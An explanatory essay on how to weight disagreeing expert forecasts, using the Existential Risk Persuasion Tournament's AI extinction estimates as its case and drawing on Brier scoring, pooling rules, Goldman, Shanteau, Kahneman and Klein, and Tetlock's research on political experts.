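# Whose forecasts deserve weight? Criteria for judging expertise, applied to AI risk

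## What does it mean to give an expert's forecast weight?

Governments, companies and researchers often ask experts how likely a future event is, and the experts often disagree. Whoever uses the forecasts has to decide how much each one should count. The weight of a person's or group's forecast is its share of a combined forecast. Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have all studied how to set weights. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard case because experts disagree widely and the outcome may be decades away.

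In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 domain experts, who were trained in the fields the questions covered, and 89 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. Rose Hadshar and the institute give a median of 3% for the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% for 88 superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not bring the two groups materially closer. A reader who wants one number therefore has to combine the two forecasts or choose between them.

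### Scoring a probability

Judging someone's probabilities requires a series of forecasts, since a single 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

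Squaring the gap also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

On the extinction question alone, the score is nearly useless, because hardly anyone would be left to calculate it if humanity died out, and the two forecasts would score almost the same if humanity survived to 2100. The 3% forecast would earn 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, a difference that a single ordinary question about rain would outweigh.

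A forecaster's average Brier score over many forecasts reflects two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Discrimination, which many papers call resolution, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *How to measure metacognition* splits the average Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution.

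If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The average Brier score is 0.21, all of it from the variance of the weather. Another forecaster says 60% on 40 days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but can tell which days are more likely to be wet, so the average score improves to 0.15.

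### Combining 3% and 0.38%

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is a weighted average. If the AI experts' forecast of 3% gets weight w and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% gets weight 1 − w, the combined forecast is w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%.

| How to combine the two medians | Result |
|---|---|
| AI experts only | 3% |
| Nine to one in favour of the AI experts | 2.74% |
| Equal weights | 1.69% |
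| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.07% |
| Weights by headcount (29 and 88) | 1.03% |
| Nine to one in favour of the superforecasters | 0.64% |
| Superforecasters only | 0.38% |

Choosing one side's forecast, as in the first and last rows, is the same as taking a weighted average with a weight of zero on the other side. Survey organisers who invite only AI researchers likewise give everybody else a weight of zero. Counting everyone equally isn't neutral either. If each person rather than each group counts equally, the AI experts get about a quarter of the weight only because fewer of them answered. Some analysts, following Roger Cooke, compute weights from how experts do on test questions.

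The geometric mean works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. The two forecasts correspond to odds of 0.0309 and 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.07%. When probabilities are small, the choice between this rule and the ordinary average can matter as much as the weights. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001%, an equally weighted ordinary average would still give 1.5%, because it can't fall below half of the 3% forecast, however low the other forecast is. The geometric mean would drop to about 0.02%.

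The right rule for combining forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which several of these rules are correct. Averaging is correct when one of several alternative accounts is true and nobody knows which. Each forecast's weight is then the probability that its account is true, so giving the AI experts nine-to-one weight means being 90% confident that their way of thinking about the problem is right. The geometric mean is exact in a few other cases, including when both forecasts are based on the same evidence.

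If the forecasters instead have separate evidence, are calibrated, and started from the same probability, the correct procedure is to multiply their two odds and divide by the starting odds. If both groups started at 0.1% and each found independent reasons to go higher, the combined probability is about 10.5%, far above either forecast. If they started at 1%, the same two forecasts combine to about 1.15%.

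That calculation is a poor model of the XPT, where the groups had no agreed starting point and spent months exchanging arguments. It is also easy to update too far by treating related evidence as independent. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for a disease, where a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely. Still, Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts, by far the most popular method, is always sub-optimal because it does not combine what the forecasters separately know. They recommend making the average more extreme. The right adjustment depends on how much of the forecasters' information is separate, which is seldom known.

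Forecasts can also be kept separate. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, argues for analysing the decision under each view when experts belong to different schools of thought, to see whether the result changes. Sometimes it doesn't change. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks, the XPT's experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, despite an eightfold gap between their forecasts. Someone making only that decision doesn't need to weight the forecasts.

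### How can a layperson choose?

Most people who need to weigh experts' forecasts are not experts themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. Broadly, the layperson can assess either the issue or the people, as a later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out. Goldman chose to assess the people, because he assumed that the experts' training gives them an advantage over the layperson on the issue. *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence about the people.

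A layperson can look first at the experts' arguments, but usually cannot check the premises and often cannot tell whether they support the conclusion. A layperson can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman allows this as an indirect sign of greater expertise. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give the same impression.

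Agreement among other experts seems more solid, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that this expert believes the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four. An equally good second expert who agrees independently multiplies the odds by four again, but one who always copies the first leaves them unchanged, as does every further copyist. Goldman shows that even a colleague who follows the first expert only 80% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

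Both groups in the XPT had social ties among their members. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a community with a long-standing concern about extinction, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Twenty people saying 3%, or eighty saying 0.4%, may therefore amount to far fewer independent opinions.

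Goldman's next source is what other experts think of an expert. This includes credentials, since a degree or a post shows that established people in the field once found the holder competent. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested such judgments in six workshops with 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own field, then answered the questions. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, and in every workshop the ratings rose with years of experience. But the ratings barely predicted accuracy. For answers given after discussion, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative figure means that people of higher status were more accurate, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant.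 The workshops were small, though, and five of the six figures were negative, so people of higher status may still be modestly more accurate. Among the 76 participants in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, title, age and employer made no clear difference to performance, but those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the rest.

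Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests and biases more easily than they can judge competence. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps when only one side has something to gain, but on AI both sides may. People who build the systems profit from public confidence in them, and people who study the dangers depend on funders who take the dangers seriously. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to spot, because everyone a layperson might consult has it.

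That leaves track record, which Goldman thought might be the best source. Laypeople can use it because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become obvious to anyone. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell which astronomers were right. Whether humanity goes extinct by 2100 will not become obvious in time to help. Forecasters can be judged on short-run questions instead, but good results on a few of them can be luck, and skill on them may not carry over to long-run questions. Once 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so their accuracy gave almost no guidance on which view of extinction to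 believe.

Goldman did not claim that the list was complete, and for AI risk it needs a sixth entry, whether the task allows expertise at all. A person predicting coin tosses might argue well, hold a doctorate, have no money at stake and have been right many times by luck, and would still deserve no more weight than anyone else. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, conclude from the psychological literature that real skill develops only where events are somewhat predictable and people receive prompt, clear feedback. Existential risk is unpromising in this respect, since Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe it as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Where a task leaves no room for skill, there is no reason to favour one expert over another, and equal weights are as good as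 any.

### Knowing a field and forecasting it

Much of the argument over whose forecasts to trust treats knowing a field, forecasting well, and forecasting well in that field as the same thing. Goldman's definitions help distinguish them. In the weak sense, an expert thoroughly understands a field's evidence and what its leading researchers make of it, but can still be largely wrong about the field's main questions. In the strong sense, an expert must also hold many true beliefs about those questions and be able to reach true answers to new ones. Larrick and Feiler similarly require superior performance that the expert can reproduce. Their example of someone who falls short is an astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars without ever predicting anything.

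General forecasting skill seems to depend on things other than subject knowledge. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Their accuracy showed no relation to education, publications or experience, but it was moderately related to their scores on a numeracy test and their self-rated expertise in statistics. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their area. These analyses were exploratory, so the findings are tentative and need further testing.

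Judging how well someone forecasts in a field requires evidence of their forecasting in that field. A superforecaster's record on elections and exchange rates is not enough to show how well they will forecast AI, and neither is a researcher's list of publications on neural networks. Knowledge of a field may also improve only some aspects of a forecast. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology professionals and undergraduates estimated quantities such as the share of Americans who banked online. The professionals' estimates were closer to the true values, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were about as overconfident as the students. In both groups, ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so less than half the time.

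## Under what conditions does experience produce good judgement?

By the early 1990s, psychologists had two conflicting pictures of experts. Those who studied decisions found that experts made many of the same mistakes as everyone else, while cognitive scientists found that experts were better than novices at almost everything. Larrick and Feiler describe a well-known experiment in which chess masters and novices looked briefly at a board and then tried to recall the position. The masters were more accurate when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught them what chess positions look like but had not improved their memory in general.

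The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that both pictures were correct but incomplete, because the two groups had studied people doing different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had looked mainly at fields such as physics, where the problem doesn't change while the expert thinks about it.

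### Shanteau's theory and his table of tasks

Shanteau's theory of expert competence has five components. Four describe the expert, who needs enough knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills to make hard decisions, and strategies that suit the decision. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics, so someone gifted and well trained can still judge badly if the task is unsuitable. Shanteau listed ten features of tasks that help to explain when this happens.

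| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
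| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| The problem breaks down into parts | The problem does not break down into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The first two rows concern what is being judged. A soil sample looks the same when inspected again and doesn't react to the inspector's opinion. A patient changes between appointments, partly because of the treatment, and a job applicant is trying to make a good impression. Agreement matters because people who can't agree on what they are looking at can't easily learn from one another's cases, and predictability matters because it limits how well anyone can judge.

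Tolerance of errors can help experts develop good judgement (fifth row), although one might expect the opposite. Where everyone expects some mistakes, practitioners can admit theirs and learn from them, but elsewhere they may protect themselves instead. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of defensive medicine, in which fear of lawsuits leads doctors to diagnose and treat too much.

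Repetition and feedback let people improve through practice. Objective tests, problems that can be split into parts, and decision aids can help even someone who never finds out how a case ended. A laboratory can test a soil sample and show whether a soil judge was right. An accountant can check a company's debts, stock and cash separately instead of judging its finances at a glance. A formula or checklist makes it easier to treat similar cases alike.

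*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists the professions in which Shanteau did and did not find real expertise. He found it in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did well at some parts of their jobs and badly at others.

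### When can people trust an expert's intuition?

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that it leads people astray, and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works.

Klein's research began with the commanders of firefighting crews. He found that most commanders considered only one option, though he had guessed that under time pressure they would compare just two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plausible response, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the first. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer.

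Experience produces good judgement only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but there is probably no public sign that a share price is about to rise, because investors who noticed it would already have bought the share. The expert must also have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel still obeys the laws of physics, but firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

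People can learn cues without being able to name them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the signs, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

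Writers often reduce these conditions to a stable environment with fast, clear feedback. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites Shanteau, as well as Kahneman and Klein, for the claim that experts predict better with regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) keeps a little more of Shanteau's account, mentioning verifiable standards and problems that can be broken into parts.

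The short formula summarises Kahneman and Klein reasonably well, but not Shanteau, whose table has a row for whether feedback is available and none for how fast it comes. The formula also leaves out objective analysis, decomposition and decision aids, which matter most when feedback is missing. It can mislead even as a summary of Kahneman and Klein, because "stable" describes the link between cues and outcomes, which can hold in a turbulent or uncertain world. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as high-validity environments because better moves reliably improve the odds, even though any one move may fail.

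### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt sure of how well each candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein point out that an intuition comes with no indication of its source, so a pattern learned over thousands of cases can feel the same as a guess based on a superficial resemblance. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak evidence can be very consistent. For example, a recruiter who reads an applicant's CV, hears the applicant repeat it, and then calls a referee the applicant chose has three sources that agree but provide little information.

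Experts in some professions seem to know their limits. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist answering questions outside their area. Kahneman and Klein link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Declining to answer may therefore be a better sign of skill than answering confidently.

People are often expert at some parts of their job but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst may be able to judge what a company is worth but not whether its share price will rise, because the price already reflects what other analysts know.

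Fractionated expertise also helps to explain overconfidence. An intelligence analyst may get frequent confirmation of short-term judgements about a conflict, but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. The analyst's justified confidence in the short-term judgements then carries over to the long-term ones. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, therefore argue for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform.

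### Weather forecasters and clinical psychologists

Few experts have better conditions for learning from experience than weather forecasters. They predict whether it will rain in a particular place in the next 24 hours, see the result within a day, and repeat this for years. They also have measurements of pressure and wind, records of similar days, and computer models. Larrick and Feiler report that when American forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

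Forecasters may also need practice with probabilities. Bolger's conditions for good probability judgements are repeated events of the same type, no doubt about whether an event happened, usable feedback, and experience using probabilities. Bolger cites an early study in which weather forecasters were as overconfident as laypeople, and notes that American forecasters improved over the years in which they routinely gave numerical probabilities. Someone can know a subject very well without having had this practice.

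In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely with one another. They beat an operational forecasting model and did about as well as a linear regression, a statistical formula that adds up the cues with fixed weights. Accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. Weather forecasters are less successful with hail, and Bolger gives long-range weather forecasting as an example of a task too unpredictable for anyone to perform well.

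A clinical psychologist predicting whether a patient will attempt suicide, or how long a hospital stay will last, has a much harder job because the result may come late or never, and treatment may change it. Kahneman and Klein cite William Grove and colleagues' review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

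Experts make errors partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same profile.

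The effect of this problem can be calculated separately from that of unpredictability. Suppose an expert adds up weighted cues and otherwise errs only at random. The correlation between judgement and outcome is then the product of three numbers: how well the cues can predict the outcome (the task's predictability), how closely the expert's weights match the best ones, and how consistently the expert applies them. If the last two are both 0.9, the expert achieves a correlation of 0.73 on a task with predictability 0.9, but only 0.24 on a task with predictability 0.3. Perfect consistency would raise the 0.24 to 0.27, and nobody using the same cues in this way could exceed 0.3.

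Experience does little to improve clinicians' judgement. Bolger describes Howard Garb's review of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, which found that training made people more accurate but experience had almost no effect. Graduate students did as well as psychologists who had practised for years. Bolger suggests that there is not much to learn in this area. A lack of feedback could also explain the result, because a course can teach the findings of studies that followed patients up, while practitioners may never learn what happened to their own patients. Larrick and Feiler similarly point out that medical students start with the results of thousands of studies, so they don't have to discover treatments through their own mistakes.

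### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment kind if it gives people abundant, accurate feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician made the diagnosis by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients did then develop typhoid because the physician was carrying it from one mouth to the next.

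Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they have learned. Their main example is a manager who hires people using a test. If past results match future ones, apart from random error, the environment is kind. It is wicked if the manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, or if the best candidates have stopped applying and the manager hasn't noticed. It is also wicked if new employees do well because the company gives them excellent mentors, since the manager will credit the test. In the worst case, the manager hires people for their appearance, which has nothing to do with the job.

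A kind environment can still be unpredictable. A test with a lot of random error may be less useful than one the manager has learned about from a biased sample. But more cases reduce the effect of random error, while they may do nothing about a systematic gap. In one project Bolger worked on, insurance underwriters never reviewed claims made more than five years after the policy began, so thousands more policies would have taught them nothing about later claims.

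A changing world isn't necessarily wicked either. The weather changes with the seasons, but people who have lived through a few winters can learn the pattern. Hogarth and colleagues regard change as a problem when people can't infer how it works from what they have seen. The same applies to predictions outside the range of past data.

People can sometimes make an environment kinder. Hogarth and Soyer gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong, and the participants answered quite accurately after watching simulated outcomes one after another. This works only if somebody already knows enough about the process to simulate it.

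### What the criteria leave open

These conditions can show whether a task allows skill to develop, but not which people have it. Kahneman and Klein accept that talent matters and that some people learn faster than others. Reputation does little to identify skilled people, because a person's standing among peers barely predicted accuracy in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues.

It can be hard to tell whether experience has improved judgement in emergency medicine, because physicians rarely learn a patient's final diagnosis or outcome. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, found that fully qualified emergency physicians adjusted the goals they set for patients to the circumstances, while trainees did not. Experience had evidently changed how they worked. But the study compared physicians' behaviour, not patients' recovery, so it doesn't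 establish that the adjustments were improvements. Shanteau helped to develop a way of scoring experts without known outcomes, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which gives higher scores to experts who treat similar cases alike and different cases differently.

It is hard to tell from Shanteau's table which features matter, because the favourable ones tend to occur together. Grain inspection has nearly all of them and psychotherapy has hardly any, so comparing the two can't separate their effects. Shanteau also found the features by looking for differences between professions already known to perform well or badly. With ten features and 18 professions that were listed as good or bad but not both, many explanations would fit. Weather forecasters do very well even though the atmosphere never stops changing, so good feedback and good models can evidently make up for an unfavourable row. The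 rows have no agreed weights, so anyone who applies the table to a new field has to decide how much each one counts. *How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala, applied it to predictions of when advanced AI will arrive.

Whether professionals appear to have good judgement can also depend on the standard used. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in the field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the evidence. A clinician can easily beat a novice and still lose to a formula. Some of the disagreement that Shanteau set out to explain may come from this difference in standards rather than from the tasks.

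A profession's place in the table can change when someone invents a test, starts keeping records or writes a checklist. Researchers worked out which signs the neonatal nurses used to recognise infections, then turned those signs into a training programme for new nurses. But time alone does not guarantee progress. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, despite their shared experience, because nobody tested the treatment properly.

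Intuition can also fail where an explicit method succeeds. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to beat people when the cues are weak, because a formula can detect a faint pattern and apply it consistently. They also expect formulas to do better when a task is so predictable that people make errors only through lapses of attention. But a formula needs a suitable list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too much. Both formulas and experts may fail to predict an unprecedented event.

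A well-tested theory can support forecasts about events too distant for feedback. The astronomers in Goldman's example can predict the eclipse of 2130 because they have checked the same laws of motion against many earlier eclipses. Forecasters can therefore have expertise about a distant outcome if people have tested the reasoning behind the forecast on other cases that resemble the new one closely enough.

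Predictability is the hardest condition to check, because researchers often infer it from how well experts do. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is practically impossible, mainly on the evidence that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. But their article also describes baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn and still paid too much attention to how players looked. Larrick and Feiler note that statistical analysis later showed teams had been overvaluing speed compared with patience and power at bat, so the information for better judgements had been available all along. When experts fail, the task may be impossible or they may be using the wrong method, and the only way to find out is to see whether anyone else can do better on the same questions.

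## What did Tetlock find about political experts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made that comparison for politics. He became interested in political forecasting in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Events surprised both sides, and both explained away their mistakes.

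Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, including academics, government officials and journalists. He collected forecasts from them that he could score, and followed these for nearly two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

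The experts forecast events inside and outside their own specialties, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Canada would break up. Most questions had three possible outcomes. For economic growth, these might be less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

Published counts of the forecasts differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) give 82,361 in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, while Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give about 29,000 in *Forecasting Tournaments*. The larger figure probably counts the probability for each outcome separately, since a third of it is about 27,450, which is close to the smaller count. On that reading, the experts answered between 27,000 and 29,000 questions.

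### How accurate were the experts?

Tetlock compared the experts with other people and with simple and complex rules.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | Experts slightly more accurate overall |
| Well-informed people from other fields | Little or no difference |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Experts much more accurate |
| Simple extrapolation | Experts slightly less accurate |
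| Formal statistical models | Experts much less accurate |

Tetlock famously compared experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", his name for the strategy of giving each of three outcomes a one-third chance. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp. But Louis Menand, in a New Yorker review quoted by the blog Isegoria, wrote that the experts did worse.

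The two accounts are compatible, because Menand was describing calibration. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so the chimp, which gives each a one-third chance, is perfectly calibrated. But like the forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance every morning, it has no discrimination. An expert therefore beats the chimp overall only if discrimination improves the expert's score more than overconfidence lowers it.

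Overconfidence hurt the experts' accuracy a lot. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in 2017 that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 90% in such cases gets an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Saying 70% would have scored 0.21 (lower is better), so overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of what an expert knows.

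The experts also forecast less accurately than rules that required no understanding of politics, such as simple extrapolation, which predicts that whatever has been happening will continue. People tend to expect more short-term change than occurs, as Tetlock noted in the same interview, so a rule that always predicts continuity has an advantage.

The formal models did much better still. These were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. According to a passage from the book quoted by Rolling Alpha, they explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Such models need a run of past figures, so they suit questions about inflation better than questions about whether a particular leader will survive a coup.

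### Why did more knowledge add so little?

Experience, qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information made little or no difference to accuracy. Specialists were hardly better in their own field than people from other fields. Tetlock concluded, in a passage Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly". In other words, the first things a person learns about a country improve their forecasts a lot, and later ones improve them very little.

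The study places the turning point somewhere between the level of a Berkeley undergraduate and that of a political professional. Tetlock and Gardner put it at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine, which is somewhat more precise than the data allow. The well-informed non-specialists in the study were experts answering questions outside their own fields. Someone who studies Canada for a living may know little about South Africa, but probably follows world news closely and has years of practice at thinking about governments. The undergraduates had much less of this background and did far worse.

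Tschoegl and Armstrong mention that Armstrong had already reviewed about a dozen small studies in 1980 and found that expertise beyond a low threshold did not improve forecasts. Tetlock tested this idea on far more forecasts and ruled out many alternative explanations.

Still, an average over many topics can hide some on which specialists forecast better. Tetlock also asked for forecasts that would take up to 25 years to resolve. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last ones resolved in 2022.

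Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so specialist knowledge made no clear difference. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. For India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all went on to test weapons and declare themselves nuclear powers, the specialists' averages ranged from 71% to 75% and the others' from 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the others to most of the countries that did not.

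The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. For example, a country needs certain technical means to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders need a reason to want one. Borders, however, change for many different local reasons, and few people know about both secessionist politics in Nigeria and the border between India and China.

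This explanation is plausible, but Treisman offered it after seeing the results. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and only 15 participants across the two years counted as proliferation specialists. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The results show that specialist knowledge can sometimes improve forecasts made decades ahead, but they don't show how often it does.

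### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock described them as hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had taken them from an ancient Greek line about the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events with a single favourite theory and are confident in it. Foxes take ideas from several theories, accept that some of them conflict, and are less sure of their conclusions.

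Tetlock measured the styles with a questionnaire that drew on a psychological trait called need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. One question was whether the experts were more like Berlin's hedgehog or his fox. The two groups overlapped, so the names describe the ends of a scale. The styles also showed in how the experts explained their forecasts. Hedgehogs tended to add supporting points with words like "moreover", while foxes often introduced counterpoints with "but" or "however".

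Foxes were better calibrated and had better discrimination than hedgehogs. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the hedgehogs would have lost clearly to the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat simple extrapolation, though not by much. The difference had little to do with what people believed. Free-market hedgehogs and socialist hedgehogs both did badly.

Part of the difference came from how people responded to being wrong. Tetlock asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Bayes' theorem then gives how much they should change their minds once the result is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory and gives an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 57%. Collins reports that foxes made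 about 59% of the required change after a surprise and hedgehogs about 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up 67% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog 76% sure. Some hedgehogs became more confident after a surprise.

Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that hedgehogs were also especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on these questions. A likely reason is that a specialist has more facts with which to defend a favourite theory, and a longer period leaves more time for the dramatic results it predicts. The hedgehog then states an extreme probability, which leads to a large error when the forecast is wrong.

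Some hedgehogs defended their predictions by arguing that they had nearly come true, or that overestimating a threat was the safer mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these arguments, but the foxes stayed ahead. Other hedgehogs said that history would eventually prove them right. That may be true of a few, but most must be wrong because their theories contradicted one another.

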